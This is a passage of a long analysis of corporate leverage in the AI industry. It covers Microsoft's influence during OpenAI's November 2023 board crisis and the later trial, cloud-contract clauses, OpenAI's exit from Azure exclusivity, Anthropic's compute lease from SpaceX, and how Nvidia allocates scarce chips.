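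Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was meanwhile working with Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors to reinstate Altman and find new directors. The talks failed on Sunday, when the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He said in the same statement that he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft was promising to keep supplying OpenAI while hiring the people its board had removed.

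Nadella testified that hiring OpenAI's employees could have cost Microsoft about $25 billion, because it would have had to match their pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and comes to about $33 million for each of roughly 750 employees.

On Monday more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to fire Altman four days earlier. Nadella told Bloomberg that evening that anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft, and Scott repeated the offer on Tuesday morning. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman was returning.

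### The texts about the new board

While negotiating his return on Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith for their views on who should replace the directors. Musk's lawyers first filed these texts with most of the names blacked out. GeekWire later published many of the names from a version introduced during Nadella's testimony.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, as a candidate for OpenAI's board. He proposed Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Smith suggested two people connected with Netflix.

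GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto" over the board of a charity in which Microsoft had no formal role. Nadella responded that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 people, and he answered "None" when a lawyer asked what it could have done if OpenAI ignored those suggestions.

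The outcome mostly supports Nadella on how much Microsoft could impose. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. OpenAI at first chose nobody from Microsoft's list, though Desmond-Hellmann, who was on it, joined the following March. Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". The British regulator concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the directors was "not decisive". But Altman evidently wanted Microsoft's consent, since he asked its executives whether they could "live with" the final three. Microsoft could probably keep out someone from a rival company, as long as Altman did not care much about that person.

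The departing directors also won concessions: D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024, and the new board commissioned an outside review of the firing. Microsoft gained the right to a non-voting board observer in December 2023 and gave it up seven months later.

### Nadella's testimony and the verdict

The case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Epic's suit against Apple. Nadella testified on 11 May. He called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation for it, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had feared that the staff would leave en masse, and had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining Google or Musk's AI company. In an earlier deposition, he said the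 worst outcome would have been for "all these people" to leave and "go to our competition".

Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella with an interview from the time of the crisis, in which he had said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he had been talking about the technology and about reassuring customers. Asked why none of his suggested directors had a background in AI safety, he said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

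On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. It also covered the claims against Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, it made no finding on whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray a charity, or on how much power Microsoft had used in November 2023.

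### Whether Microsoft threatened to withhold compute

Neither the exhibits GeekWire describes nor the published part of the British decision contains a threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing power during the crisis. But on Saturday, the day after the firing, *Forbes* reported that some investors, who did not control Microsoft's cloud, were considering a plan to make the board's position untenable through a staff revolt, a lawsuit and "withheld cloud computing credits from Microsoft" (quoted in *More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman*, 2023).

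Other writers then explained what Microsoft might do. Kahn (2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*) wrote on Sunday that Nadella "could threaten" to cut off computing power and suspend the next payment, and that Microsoft could do great damage before OpenAI's lawyers reached a courthouse. On Monday Confino called withholding compute Microsoft's "even bigger trump card". SemiAnalysis, in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, expected Microsoft to take back capacity and give it to Altman's new team. None of them reported that Microsoft had withheld computing power or money.

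There is better evidence that Microsoft considered using its money. According to a later account by a journalist who spoke to someone close to the discussion, Microsoft's executives outlined three options on a video call on the Friday. They would begin by supporting Murati and asking the board to reverse its decision or at least explain it. If the board refused, they would use Microsoft's leverage, including the billions it had pledged but not yet handed over, to get Altman reappointed and directors replaced. If that failed, they would hire Altman and his best colleagues. Part of the outstanding pledge was in cloud computing, so the second option came close to a plan to withhold compute. It is unclear whether anyone at Microsoft put it to the directors. The Competition and Markets Authority found only "a very limited number" of direct contacts, between one Microsoft executive and one director.

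Microsoft had used the prospect of funding to influence OpenAI before. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. This was an ordinary condition for an investor to set, and the staff heard it from Altman. The British regulator also cites a Microsoft strategy paper from August 2023 as evidence of Microsoft's position as supplier. The verb is deleted from the published sentence, which reads that Microsoft "is in a position to [deleted] supply of compute to OpenAI". The regulator concluded that Microsoft's control of compute let it exert significant pressure on OpenAI in general. Its account of the five days mentions no such pressure, although a threat would have been strong evidence of the control it was looking for. The deletions could have removed a mention of one.

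In public, Microsoft committed itself to the partnership rather than threatening OpenAI. It did so in statements on Friday and Sunday, and on Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, assured staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed".

Threatening to cut off OpenAI's servers would also have put little pressure on its directors. OpenAI was reportedly taking in about $80 million a month, and with GPUs scarce it could not have moved quickly to another cloud, so losing Azure would have ruined the business. But the directors held no shares, and according to the staff letter they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Carrying out the threat would have wrecked Microsoft's own investment, alarmed its other cloud customers and hurt the employees it was trying to keep.

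Even if Microsoft made no threat, the directors may have feared that OpenAI would lose computing capacity. SemiAnalysis believed that Microsoft was on course to give OpenAI far more capacity than the contract required, and that it could legally redirect the surplus. If Altman's team had moved to Microsoft, the team would have needed those chips.

### Why the board gave way

On Sunday night the directors appointed Shear, even though senior researchers had resigned, investors were lobbying for Altman, and a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Within about a day, Microsoft publicly hired Altman, nearly all the staff threatened in a letter to follow him, and Sutskever switched sides. This timing favours explanations based on Microsoft's offer and the staff's letter, though the earlier pressures may have needed longer to work.

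To stay neutral, Microsoft would have had to keep supplying OpenAI no matter who ran it, offer nobody a job and stay out of the talks about the board.

The offer mattered because Microsoft was the only place where OpenAI's people could have continued their work almost without interruption. SemiAnalysis estimated that founding a start-up would have delayed them by more than a year, partly because they could not have got enough chips. Microsoft had the chips and the right to use GPT-4's weights. SemiAnalysis estimated a delay of only four to six months at Microsoft, even if the new team had no access to OpenAI's training data and code.

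The offer also changed what a walkout would mean to the directors. Those worried about safety might have accepted the staff scattering, since that would have slowed OpenAI's work. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue with much the same technology, and the nonprofit would have no say over it. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". This may be why directors who were willing to see the company destroyed gave in to the letter, although none of them has given that reason in the testimony made public at the trial.

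On this explanation, if Microsoft had stayed neutral, the board would probably have remained in place and Altman would not have returned. He would have started a company, and Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's venture investors might have been ready to fund one. OpenAI would have lost many researchers to the new company but kept its servers and its contract with Microsoft.

A rival explanation is that OpenAI's staff brought Altman back. The Competition and Markets Authority called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events, because OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the letter. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. If the staff acted mainly out of loyalty to Altman, it would have made less difference had Microsoft stayed neutral. Other AI companies were desperate to hire them, so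 the directors would still have faced mass resignations, and Altman would probably have returned within weeks.

But some people signed because of Microsoft rather than out of loyalty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She was one witness, called by Musk's side and testifying more than two years later, but her testimony shows how the offer could win signatures from people who disliked it. The regulator conceded that without Microsoft's active support Altman "may not have been reinstated".

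The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation, according to Kahn, and SemiAnalysis put the holdings of key employees at more than $10 million each. Kahn described investors threatening to withdraw from the sale, which would have given employees a reason to want Altman back. The investors had few other means of pressure. Fortune (2023) noted that they had no control over OpenAI and had been weighing a lawsuit.

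If the share sale was employees' main motive, they would have wanted Altman back even more had Microsoft stayed neutral, because nobody would have been promising to replace what they stood to lose. But they would have had less reason to carry out their threat to resign, since leaving would have meant giving up the shares as well. A patient board could have waited to see how many really left. The evidence for this motive is the size of the sums, and employees could easily have wanted both the money and Altman's return.

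The directors' accounts suggest they had reasons for firing Altman that they did not manage to give in time. In a deposition played at the trial, Tasha McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2024 McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, wrote in The Economist that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety protocols. Taylor and Summers rejected their account, pointing to the outside review, which had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety.

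Staff heard almost none of this in November 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors were in an awkward position because much of their evidence came from Murati herself. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* adds that Murati was in contact with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the board's original decision. Lightcap told employees that the board had not acted because of any malfeasance or safety problem. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff about "an evil coup". Toner has said that employees came to believe the only alternatives were Altman's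 return or the end of the company.

If the board lost because it did not explain its decision, a neutral Microsoft would have given it more time but no better case. But the board's silence also helps explain why Microsoft did not stay neutral. Nadella testified that his first concern was whether the directors had found fraud, a security risk or some ethical violation, and according to the account of the Friday call, his executives wanted an explanation before they tried anything else. A convincing explanation might have kept Microsoft behind Murati, in which case the staff would have had no new subsidiary to threaten to join.

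The silence and the share sale explain only why so many employees were angry or anxious enough to sign. Microsoft's offer seems the best explanation for why the directors believed that 700 people would actually leave, because it promised each of them a job, computing power and probably the value of their shares. If Microsoft had stayed neutral, the directors would have had a fair chance of keeping Altman out, though they would have been left with a smaller and much poorer OpenAI.

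## Compute contracts: exclusivity, notice periods and capacity taken back

In November 2023 OpenAI's contract required it to run everything on Microsoft's cloud, so it could not have moved to another provider even if one had had the capacity. It has since negotiated its way out of that requirement. Its competitor Anthropic took a different risk in May 2026, when it rented data centres from Elon Musk's SpaceX under agreements that either company could end on 90 days' notice.

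### The clauses that create dependence

An exclusivity clause obliges a customer to buy from one supplier for as long as the contract lasts. Switching suppliers is somewhat harder even afterwards, because the customer's engineers have never run the product anywhere else.

A right of first refusal is milder than exclusivity. The customer may look for other suppliers but must offer each new order to its existing supplier first, and can go elsewhere only if that supplier declines. The existing supplier therefore learns what its customer plans to build, and rivals may hesitate to prepare offers for orders that it can take first.

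Under a minimum purchase commitment, the customer owes an agreed sum whether or not it uses the servers, so a customer that leaves early has to pay both the old supplier and the new one. The commitment gives a supplier much less leverage when it threatens a cut-off, because a customer normally stops owing money for a service the supplier has withdrawn. It can still hurt a customer whose own income is less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

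A notice period gives the customer time to find a replacement before the service stops. In the earlier calculation, a cut-off cost the target L × T + S: its daily loss times the days it needs to switch, plus the cost of moving. With N days' notice, the cost falls to

L × (T − N) + S,

or to S alone if N is at least as long as T. The company in that example lost $200,000 a day, needed 60 days to switch and paid $3 million to move. Thirty days' notice would cut its loss from $15 million to $9 million. At a 40 percent chance of a cut-off, the threat would then be worth $3.6 million, and the company would refuse the $4 million demand it had previously accepted.

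Notice protects customers less when they rent whole data centres. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share sale, puts the industry benchmark for building a 100-megawatt data centre at about two years. The first cluster of the company's Colossus site came online in 122 days, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. Even at the faster pace, building a replacement would take a day longer than a 90-day notice period, so the notice helps only a customer that can find existing servers to rent.

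A termination-for-cause clause lets one party end a contract early if the other breaks it. Parler's contract claim against Amazon depended on such a clause. A contract can also make leaving expensive. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, a maker of programming software, and took an option to buy the company. If SpaceX dropped the option, or Cursor ended it over a material breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic contain no comparable penalty for giving notice.

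### How OpenAI escaped exclusivity

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in 2019. OpenAI eventually wanted more servers than Microsoft was willing to build, and the two companies loosened the arrangement in steps.

| Date | Change | Effect on OpenAI's outside option |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI starts using Oracle's data centres through Microsoft's Azure platform | Small, because Microsoft still stood between OpenAI and the servers |
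| January 2025 | A right of first refusal replaces exclusivity for new capacity | OpenAI can buy elsewhere when Microsoft declines |
| March 2025 | CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, agrees to supply $11.9 billion of computing power over five years | A direct contract with a company that had mostly served Microsoft |
| Mid-2025 | Google becomes a supplier | A large competitor of Microsoft's, with chips of its own design |
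| July to September 2025 | Oracle agrees to supply 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years | Very large, but most of it still to be built |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | OpenAI can order new capacity from anyone |
| November 2025 | Amazon agrees to supply $38 billion of computing power over seven years | Some servers available immediately |

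Only some of these contracts reduced OpenAI's switching time. Oracle's future data centres would not have helped OpenAI if Microsoft had stopped serving it in 2025, although they weakened any long-term threat from Microsoft. CoreWeave and Amazon had working machines, but OpenAI had ordered them for its own growth, so they were not held in reserve. In an emergency, OpenAI could have moved some work to them, probably by delaying the training of new models to keep ChatGPT running.

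In exchange, Microsoft came out of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring with about 27 percent of the new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now choose who supplied its additional servers, but if it left Azure, it would still have to pay for a large amount of capacity it no longer used.

OpenAI also still had to offer its API, the service that lets developers' programs send requests to its models, only on Microsoft's Azure. It could train a model on Amazon's servers but could not freely sell access to it through Amazon. This restriction became a problem in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to distribute a new OpenAI product for building AI agents. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action over the deal. An exclusivity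 clause thus lets a supplier threaten a lawsuit, which is more believable than a threat to switch off servers because suing does not interrupt anyone's service.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again in April. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, although Microsoft remains its main cloud supplier and normally gets new products first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Microsoft has also been reducing its dependence on OpenAI, and the revised terms leave it free to compete with OpenAI directly, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

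Microsoft would still lose a lot of revenue without OpenAI. It booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next quarter alone, OpenAI brought it $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more heavily, for around 70 percent of its revenue, according to Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI as a customer, but it would have to justify its new data centres to shareholders.

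### The British decision on control

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive. It announced on 5 March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can influence another company's policy, one with de facto control can in practice determine it, and one with a controlling interest usually holds most of the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, so it could open a merger investigation only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

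The authority decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's directors and had not driven Altman's return. Its strongest means of pressure was OpenAI's need for computing power, and the January 2025 changes had reduced that need by letting OpenAI buy elsewhere. The authority added that it had ruled only on whether it had jurisdiction to review the partnership, and had not cleared it of competition problems.

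The timing probably helped Microsoft. The authority had been working on the case for more than a year when exclusivity ended, and it announced its decision six weeks later. Under the old contract, the evidence on computing power would have pointed more strongly towards control, though the evidence about the board would have been the same. The legal test is also demanding. Microsoft would have had to be able to determine OpenAI's policy in general, whereas a supplier can force a customer to give way on a single matter with far less power.

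### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

SpaceX entered the AI business by acquiring xAI, the maker of Grok and builder of the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. On 6 May it announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX later reported in filings that the deal also covered part of Colossus II, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,850 per GPU.

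Musk had often insulted Anthropic, but said he was impressed after spending time with its senior staff. He then wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the posts, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

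It is unclear whether the contracts contain such a right, because SpaceX has published only a summary, which mentions no clause about harm to humanity. SpaceX would need such a clause only during the initial period, when neither side may give ordinary notice. After that, it can end the contracts without giving a reason.

### A term to 2029 or a lease of 180 days

SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, described the length of its computing deal with Anthropic differently. SpaceX's first public prospectus, dated 20 May, said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on the full term. Eight days later, Musk wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He described a 180-day lease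 with a 90-day notice period, according to Reuters, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

The passage that Willison (2026) quoted from the May prospectus mentions no minimum period. SpaceX added one in the amended version, which allowed either side to give 90 days' notice only "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so the two descriptions largely agree. The deal could last until May 2029, but each company could count on only the first six months. Investors who multiplied the monthly price by three years were including money that Anthropic had not firmly promised. In June, Musk wrote that the deal might continue at a higher or lower price or might end, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

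SpaceX had a legal reason to emphasise the short notice. American securities rules require a company to publish any contract on which its business is "substantially dependent", and the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff asked why SpaceX had not filed its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings, quotes the reply of 1 June, in which SpaceX argued that a contract either side could leave so easily was inconsistent with substantial dependence, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left.

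By October the deal was much larger and harder to leave. Anthropic gave the new terms in the prospectus for its own share sale.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Total over the full term | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Longest term | To May 2029 | Into 2029 |
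| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | About early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Most of the $120.5 billion is still uncertain. If both companies gave notice as soon as they could, Anthropic would pay the full price for at most six months, from December to the end of May. That comes to $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the total.

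### Who depends more on whom

SpaceX reported that one unnamed buyer of computing power, "Customer B", supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic, which has therefore overtaken the US government. SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $14.6 billion, so Anthropic paid it about $5.0 billion. At the full price it would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at $9.5 billion, Anthropic's share would be

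9.3 / (9.3 + 9.5) ≈ 49 percent.

Google, SpaceX's second large tenant after Anthropic, has agreed to pay about $920 million a month. In the third quarter, the only customer besides Anthropic above 10 percent of SpaceX's revenue had 16.6 percent, and was probably several government agencies counted together, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google must therefore have contributed less than 10 percent. These figures do not support Udinmwen's (2026) claim, made in November in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, that the two tenants together bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The claim would become true once both pay the full price, if SpaceX's other businesses do not grow much.

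Anthropic has not published the share of its computing capacity that comes from SpaceX, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Anthropic did not name the short-term supplier, but the $5.0 billion matches what Customer B paid SpaceX, and SpaceX is the only supplier Anthropic names whose agreements either side can end on 90 days' notice.

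If SpaceX supplied all of it, the company received about half of Anthropic's compute spending. Its share of Anthropic's capacity would be smaller, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute on longer contracts. At a price 50 percent higher, SpaceX would have supplied about 41 percent of the capacity, and at double the price about 34 percent. In a sudden cut-off in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic would therefore have lost a third or more of its computing power, and SpaceX a third of its revenue.

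Anthropic would find it difficult to replace that capacity in early 2027. It has far larger deals with other suppliers, including $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to the draft prospectus summarised in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). But those contracts run for years, and the capacity cannot all arrive at once. Of about $895 billion in total commitments, some $214 billion can still be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that $214 billion after September 2027, but SpaceX could give it notice from January 2027.

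Anthropic also spent years building software to distribute its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This shortens a move to a new supplier, provided the supplier has room. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is also leasing dedicated data centres from partners, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first. It told investors that those suppliers might also learn about its business from its use of their machines, which is the informational advantage Farrell and Newman described in states that control a network hub.

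SpaceX seems to have better alternatives. If chips remain scarce, it should find other tenants, or it could use the GPUs for Grok. But it is unlikely to find one customer to pay $3.1 billion a month at short notice, and part of the capacity may suit its own work badly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with mismatched chips and delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Those problems would matter less to a tenant that used only that site. SpaceX's AI business also lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and made its first profit in the third, when Anthropic was its largest customer.

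Anthropic and SpaceX therefore depend on each other about equally for now, but the balance will probably shift in Anthropic's favour as its longer contracts begin to deliver. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX agreements first, because they are expensive and easy to end. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

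There is no documented case of capacity being taken back under the agreements. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that they were still in place on 20 November 2026, despite Musk's renewed public attacks on Claude. Less than a week later, Udinmwen reported that Musk had warned SpaceX's engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, because Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity. Musk had also pushed aside some of SpaceX's own AI projects.

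Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August. Instead, by October at the latest, it agreed to supply far more capacity and not to give notice before 2027. This suggests that it wanted the income more than the freedom to take the machines back. The agreement is weaker evidence of how SpaceX would act in a real dispute with Anthropic, which the two companies have not yet had.

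## Who gets scarce AI chips, and who decides

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX at least name the dates from which either side may give notice. A company waiting for new chips has less protection, because its supplier can delay delivery without ending any agreement. Nvidia (2025) announced in November that its GPUs for cloud companies were "sold out". By the following summer its quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and Nvidia (2026) reported that demand was still accelerating. In such a shortage, the manufacturer, a cloud company, an executive who runs several businesses, or a government may decide who waits.

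### How the queue works

Nvidia mostly makes buyers wait rather than raising its prices until demand falls to match supply. Large customers order many months ahead, and Nvidia uses their orders and forecasts to reserve production at TSMC and memory makers. Hudson Labs, an analysis firm, put these supply and capacity commitments at $279 billion in July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. A buyer that orders early and can pay in advance is therefore likely to do better than one that orders late, even if nobody favours it.

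Nvidia still has to choose which customers to supply when orders exceed production. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to "allocate fairly" and to avoid sending chips to data centres that were not ready. That rule is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting idle, but Nvidia has to judge who is ready, and its financial backing can help a customer become ready. An exhibit to Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly report shows that a landlord in Piketon, Ohio, would lease a data-centre site to an unnamed tenant only if Nvidia guaranteed part of the property's value. Nvidia capped its liability for this and related guarantees at $105 billion, for sites with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.

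Many chips reach their users through another company. Two direct customers accounted for 22 and 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies, so a late delivery may be the server maker's fault.

| Who allocates | What the customer has | How the customer ends up waiting |
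|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | An order, sometimes with money paid in advance | A later delivery date or a smaller first shipment |
| Cloud company | A reservation, or a quota that caps how much its account may use | The cloud company declines to raise the quota or has no servers in that region |
| Head office | A place in the company's budget | Another team's project comes first |
| Government | An application for an export licence | Officials have not yet decided |

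### What a delay costs

Waiting for chips is expensive, as Huang explained to investors in February 2026. "Compute is revenues", he said, because an AI company without computing power has nothing to sell (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose a small cloud company is waiting for 10,000 GPUs that it could rent out at $3 an hour each. If they arrive 90 days late, it loses up to

10,000 × $3 × 24 × 90 = $64.8 million

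in sales, while it continues to pay for the building and the loan. Its customers may also sign with a competitor that has chips.

Now suppose the company could save $20 million by buying part of its next order from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. If it sees a 40 percent chance that Nvidia would respond with a 90-day delay, the expected loss is $25.9 million, so it will stay with Nvidia. It would buy from AMD only if it thought the chance was below about 31 percent. This can happen without Nvidia threatening anyone or even knowing that the company was considering AMD. A buyer's fear of delay is therefore good evidence that it depends on Nvidia, but weak evidence that Nvidia is coercing it.

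A buyer whose chips arrive late will struggle to prove why. It may have ordered later than others, its data centre may have been behind schedule, or a component may have run short. An investigator would have to compare buyers who ordered the same chips at the same time, with sites equally ready, and check whether those who also used rival chips waited longer. Nvidia alone holds most of those records, and close matches would be rare because there are so few very large buyers.

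### Nvidia and the newer clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and also design their own. Nvidia also helped CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that does not make chips, to grow. It invested about $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023, when the H100, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, was extremely scarce. CoreWeave became one of the first companies to offer the H100 in large numbers, and that August it borrowed $2.3 billion with its GPUs as collateral.

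Nvidia owned about 6 percent of CoreWeave when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. That September, Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it invested another $2 billion. CoreWeave was one of many such investments. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) put Nvidia's spending on stakes in private companies and other unlisted securities at $17.5 billion for the year to January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before. Critics call such deals circular because the companies often spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

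Company filings document Nvidia's investments, but the claim that CoreWeave got chips ahead of other buyers because Nvidia owned part of it is an inference. Two US senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that competition authorities had investigated Nvidia for favouring companies in which it holds a stake, but their source was an opinion article. CoreWeave had other advantages. It ordered early, used only Nvidia's GPUs and had sites with power. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to want more cloud companies that would never compete with it.

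The shortage left Microsoft with less capacity than it needed, so it rented from the newcomer, CoreWeave, and supplied 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Microsoft could still use the chips Nvidia sold to CoreWeave, but it had to rent them from a company that Nvidia partly owned.

### Buyers who feared slower deliveries

Complaints about how Nvidia treated customers who also bought from its rivals became widely known in 2024, mainly through the technology news site The Information. Capital Brief relayed the site's report that employees of some customers feared Nvidia would charge them more or supply fewer chips if their companies also bought from AMD. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft was reportedly worried that Nvidia would deliver its GPUs more slowly if it did not also buy Nvidia's networking cables. Rivals told the US Justice Department that customers who bought both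 GPUs and cables from Nvidia paid less for each.

Nvidia answered that it "wins on merit", follows all laws and makes sure customers can choose whatever suits them best. It didn't publish delivery records that would settle the question.

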